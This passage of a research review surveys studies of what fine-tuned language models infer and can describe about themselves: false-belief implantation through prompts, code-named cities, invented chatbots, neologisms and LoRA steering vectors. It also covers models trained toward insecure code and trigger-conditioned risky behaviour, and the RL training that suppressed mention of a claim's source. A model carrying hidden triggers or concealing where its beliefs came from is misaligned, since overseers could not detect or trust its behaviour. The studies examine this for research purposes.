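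For example, they told the model that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, then asked roughly how high Canada's capital was above sea level. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the claim and the model didn't cite the prompt as its source in either the answer or the chain of thought. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 claims added about 10 percentage points.

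The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which may have made them easier to accept. On false claims from two public data sets, the rate reached only about 60% after training on 4,000 claims.

The model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about each claim when it answered causal questions or made estimates, both for claims about events before the training cutoff and for claims that contradicted general knowledge. It did worse on practical tasks and when challenged. After two rebuttals, it still held the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Its success may not carry over to larger models. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the claims, but it did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time.

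Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following a claim without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate, but they acknowledge that a model can learn not to mention the prompt without believing the claim more firmly.

To look for hidden doubt, researchers converted the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". After a false claim, the original model's activations yielded many of these terms, and the trained model's yielded almost none. But training also reduced the terms for false statements elsewhere in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which claims the model would defend when challenged. The absence of these terms is therefore weak evidence that the model believes a claim.

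#### Effects on unrelated things

Training on a false claim can also change answers that have no logical connection to it. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, were real or fictional. For each name, they calculated

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

where P is the probability the model gives to each word as its answer. The separation score is the average p for real things minus the average for invented things, so a perfect score is 1.

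| Model | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept claims in its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Document training reduced the separation from 0.938 to 0.620, entirely because the models became more likely to call invented things real. They were much better at recognising famous fiction such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925. The training therefore seems to have weakened their tendency to treat unfamiliar names as invented more than their knowledge of particular fictional names.

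An average p of 0.343 still favours "fictional", and the question had no option for an unfamiliar name. But the increase from 0.008 is large for models that had each learned only one false claim. After this kind of training, a model that accepts a new invented name may have become more likely to accept unfamiliar names in general, even if it has learned nothing about that one.

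## Naming a concept learned only from indirect evidence

In synthetic document fine-tuning, the training texts state the claim the model must later apply. In other experiments, researchers train a model only on a thing's properties, examples or relations, and then ask it directly what the thing is.

### Five unnamed cities

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five cities code names such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, and another placed the city north of Kinshasa. No example identified the city as Paris. A single distance only places a city somewhere on a huge circle, so the model had to combine several examples to identify it.

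The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 each for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They compared each of these five cities only with known cities at least 2,000 km away, because nearby towns would have revealed the answer. They also added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so that the model could not match them to distances it had memorised.

Ten models trained in this way named the right city 56% of the time on average without a chain of thought. Had they learned only the five cities, and not which code belonged to which city, they would have scored about 20%. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the other four options came from nearby countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

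The prompt made the task easier by stating, in both training and testing, that the codes stood for real cities in a company's database, so the model did not have to work out what kind of thing City 50337 was.

The cities were also famous. When the city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even when the training examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing it from a small French city. The 56% therefore applies to cities that the model was already likely to name.

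#### The same evidence in the prompt

GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when tested this way, but still worse than fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning used far more examples, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since going from 10 examples to 200 in the prompt helped little or not at all.

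Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite for reversed facts, where the prompt worked far better. A model can answer a reversed question by finding one sentence in its prompt, but it has to combine many distances to identify City 50337. Treutlein and colleagues also did not let it write out any reasoning. A current model that could reason first might well work out the city from the prompt.

#### Coins and functions

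The researchers also trained models on single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% reliability, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' answers about the bias were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

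In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, each named with a random string, from pairs of inputs and outputs. It could often write the definition of a function such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. It could also work out an input from an output, although it had trained only in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoids the reversal curse here because it could already invert simple functions. Once it has identified the function as x + 14, it can subtract 14 from the output to find the input.

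### Invented chatbots

A chatbot's behaviour can also be indirect evidence of which chatbot it is. The first experiments in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested the reverse direction, from description to behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German or showing it any examples.

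Before fine-tuning, the model behaved correctly 2% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. Training on 300 copies of each description raised the rate to at most 6%, which the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 paraphrases of each raised it to 17%. As with the invented biographies, varied wording made the model better able to use the fact.

Even small models could learn to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them. Some failures may have had other causes. For example, one chatbot was supposed to reply with a country's international calling code, which the model may not have known.

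The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. The model then had to combine one document linking the company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%.

#### From behaviour back to the name

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested the opposite direction, from behaviour to name. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which gives wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). The training data included no examples of these behaviours. They then put examples of one behaviour in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

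After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it already did so 49% of the time with no examples, so Pangolin was close to its default answer. Examples of the other two behaviours did not lead it to the right names, and it called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini failed on all three behaviours.

Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the success with Pangolin. The model may have recognised the behaviour as "answers in German" and then looked up which chatbot does that. Or training may have given the name and the description similar representations, so that activating one also activates the other. The first explanation requires a reverse lookup, from description to name, which the model had already practised if its training included questions such as "Which chatbot answers in German?"

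In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with a growing share of words beginning with vowels. The model previously trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% after four stages, while a model without that training took all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often during the first five stages than before they began, but less often after that. The descriptions therefore seem to have made the behaviour easier to learn, although the increase in the model's use of the name did not last.

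### A new word defined by examples

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's input embedding, leaving all other weights fixed. Each training prompt ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word named, followed by an example answer, which might be very short, flattering or deliberately wrong. None of the examples explained the word's meaning.

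The researchers then asked the model to define the word. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they put them in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much the model's behaviour changed:

score = (result − original model's result) / (training examples' result − original model's result)

A score of 100% means that the model behaved as much like the concept as the training examples did.

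| Concept taught | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them as instructions, based on Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. Gemini could also have used the style of those answers. If they were all very short, for example, it could have recommended short answers regardless of their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word "like". Gemma produced the single synonyms alone, so they are a stricter test of whether it can name what it has learned.

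#### Odd definitions that work

Some of the synonyms make little sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. The researchers assumed this was a mistake, but then tried asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, shrank from 37 sentences to 4.

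Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, but not all of them show that the model has found the concept. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. These words may partly reflect the starting point, and asking for a precise answer might shorten a reply anyway. Odd words don't always work either. For example, "record", another synonym offered for one-sentence answers, had no effect on their length.

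A working synonym therefore shows only that a word affects behaviour in a similar way, not that the model understands the concept. In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt notes that researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

### One vector for many answers

Hewitt's new word is a single vector (a list of numbers), and the unchanged model uses it to produce both the behaviour and the definition. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) that ordinary fine-tuning often does something similar in experiments like the one with the unnamed cities.

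They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps the original weights W fixed and trains two smaller tables of weights, A and B. For incoming activations x, the changed part of the model outputs

Wx + sBAx

where s is a fixed scale. The added part, sBAx, could in principle be different for every word. Wang and colleagues found that it was often almost the same vector v, so that

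new activations ≈ old activations + v

Suppose v makes the model treat "City 12345" as it treats "Tokyo". The model can then use everything it has already learned about Tokyo, including the city's name, country and food. Training on distances would reward this change, because the model can use what it has learned about Tokyo's location.

#### How they tested it

The researchers restricted fine-tuning to one layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. Adding this common direction to the original model produced much of the same generalisation, although less reliably for the functions.

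Finally, they trained a vector from scratch. It did as well as LoRA or better at identifying cities and functions, and at reporting a habit of making risky or safe choices. The vector extracted from a model trained to make safe choices could be partly converted into words, including "cautious" and "lowering" but also "clarinet".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to write insecure code or to play a game where the goal was to get someone to say a secret word. The table shows how often the models correctly described their trained behaviour.

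| Trained behaviour | LoRA in one layer | Vector extracted from LoRA | Vector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues used the smallest possible form of LoRA, which can only add vectors along one line, so it is no surprise that they found a single direction. Their results do show that adding a fixed vector is enough. However, many of the questions asked for one word, such as whether the model's code was secure or insecure, and a vector that only made "insecure" more likely would have passed. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were also almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other gave scores of only 10% to 22%. The models seem to have learned something specific to risk or to code, rather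 than a general ability to describe themselves.

Training on synthetic documents leaves a similar trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could use the change in models' activations to identify what they had been trained on. This doesn't show that the change causes the models' answers to indirect questions.

#### What the vector does not explain

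Wang and colleagues trained each model on one city or function at a time, and added their trained vectors only where the code name for that city or function appeared. One vector alone cannot distinguish five cities, so a model that learns five at once, like those of Treutlein and colleagues, would need a different vector for each code name. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-3.5 learned the cities this way.

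In another test, the models learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. A fixed vector was enough to produce this behaviour, presumably because later layers responded to the trigger. But neither LoRA nor the vector enabled the models to report that they had a trigger, so this test doesn't show whether some kinds of self-description need more than a vector.

The vectors are also harder to interpret than the explanation suggests. In early layers, simply adding the difference between the activations for "London" and its code name made the code name act like "London". But the trained vectors were very different from that difference, and from one another when the researchers repeated the training. The vector for Tokyo converted into unrelated fragments such as "teger" and "URI". Apparently, several changes can make a model treat a code name as a known thing.

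Fine-tuning all of Gemma's layers, which is more common, almost completely failed to teach it to identify the cities or functions. Wang and colleagues think restricting training to one layer prevents overfitting. Their explanation therefore applies when the generalisation works, but it doesn't predict when it will.

### What a name shares with its properties

A model can identify City 50337 from its distances to other cities and still be unable to name the velmick when asked which bird lines its nest with snail shells. City 50337 is Paris, and the model already learned the name, country and location of Paris in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect the code to this knowledge. The velmick is new to the model, which has only the links that fine-tuning creates. Training on the velmick's feathers and nest might still teach a model to call it a bird, because the model already knows about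 birds.

The same difference may explain why the models could choose a common food in City 50337, which requires first identifying the city or its country. In Gemma, the change that identified Tokyo worked when the researchers made it at the code name itself, in layers 14 to 16. That left many layers for a second lookup. When a two-hop question joins two invented facts, the model may not find the bridge entity until too few layers remain for the second lookup.

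If this is right, a model should be worse at connecting evidence about a place it has never encountered. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides some support. Park trained small models from scratch on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, then added 100 invented "Atlantis" cities in the Atlantic. A model fine-tuned on angles between cities could also use the Atlantis cities in other tasks, but a model fine-tuned on distances could use them only for distances.

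Fine-tuning on distances together with another task gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone. With distances included, a linear probe trained on real cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as without them. A model trained on Atlantis from the start represented it as accurately as anywhere else, so its location did not cause the errors. Treutlein and colleagues succeeded with distances and directions, perhaps because their models only had to recognise a familiar city. But Park's models were much smaller and were trained only on geometry, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

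Models can also connect properties that have no real relationship. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people, each of whom lived in one of five places. For some people, the training data also gave a second fact, such as the language they spoke or the programming language they used. The models then had to infer the second fact for everyone else. They were almost always right about spoken languages, which follow from where people live. But some also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, from as few as four people per pair.

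Huang and colleagues call these arbitrary inferences hallucinations, which seems harsh, since every example the models had seen fitted the pattern. The results varied widely. For countries and programming languages, OLMo 7B ranked an average of only 0.15 wrong answers above the right one, while Qwen 2 7B ranked 3.63 above it, which is worse than guessing among the five programming languages. Where the models succeeded, they had linked two properties through the people who shared them, without any known concept to explain the link.
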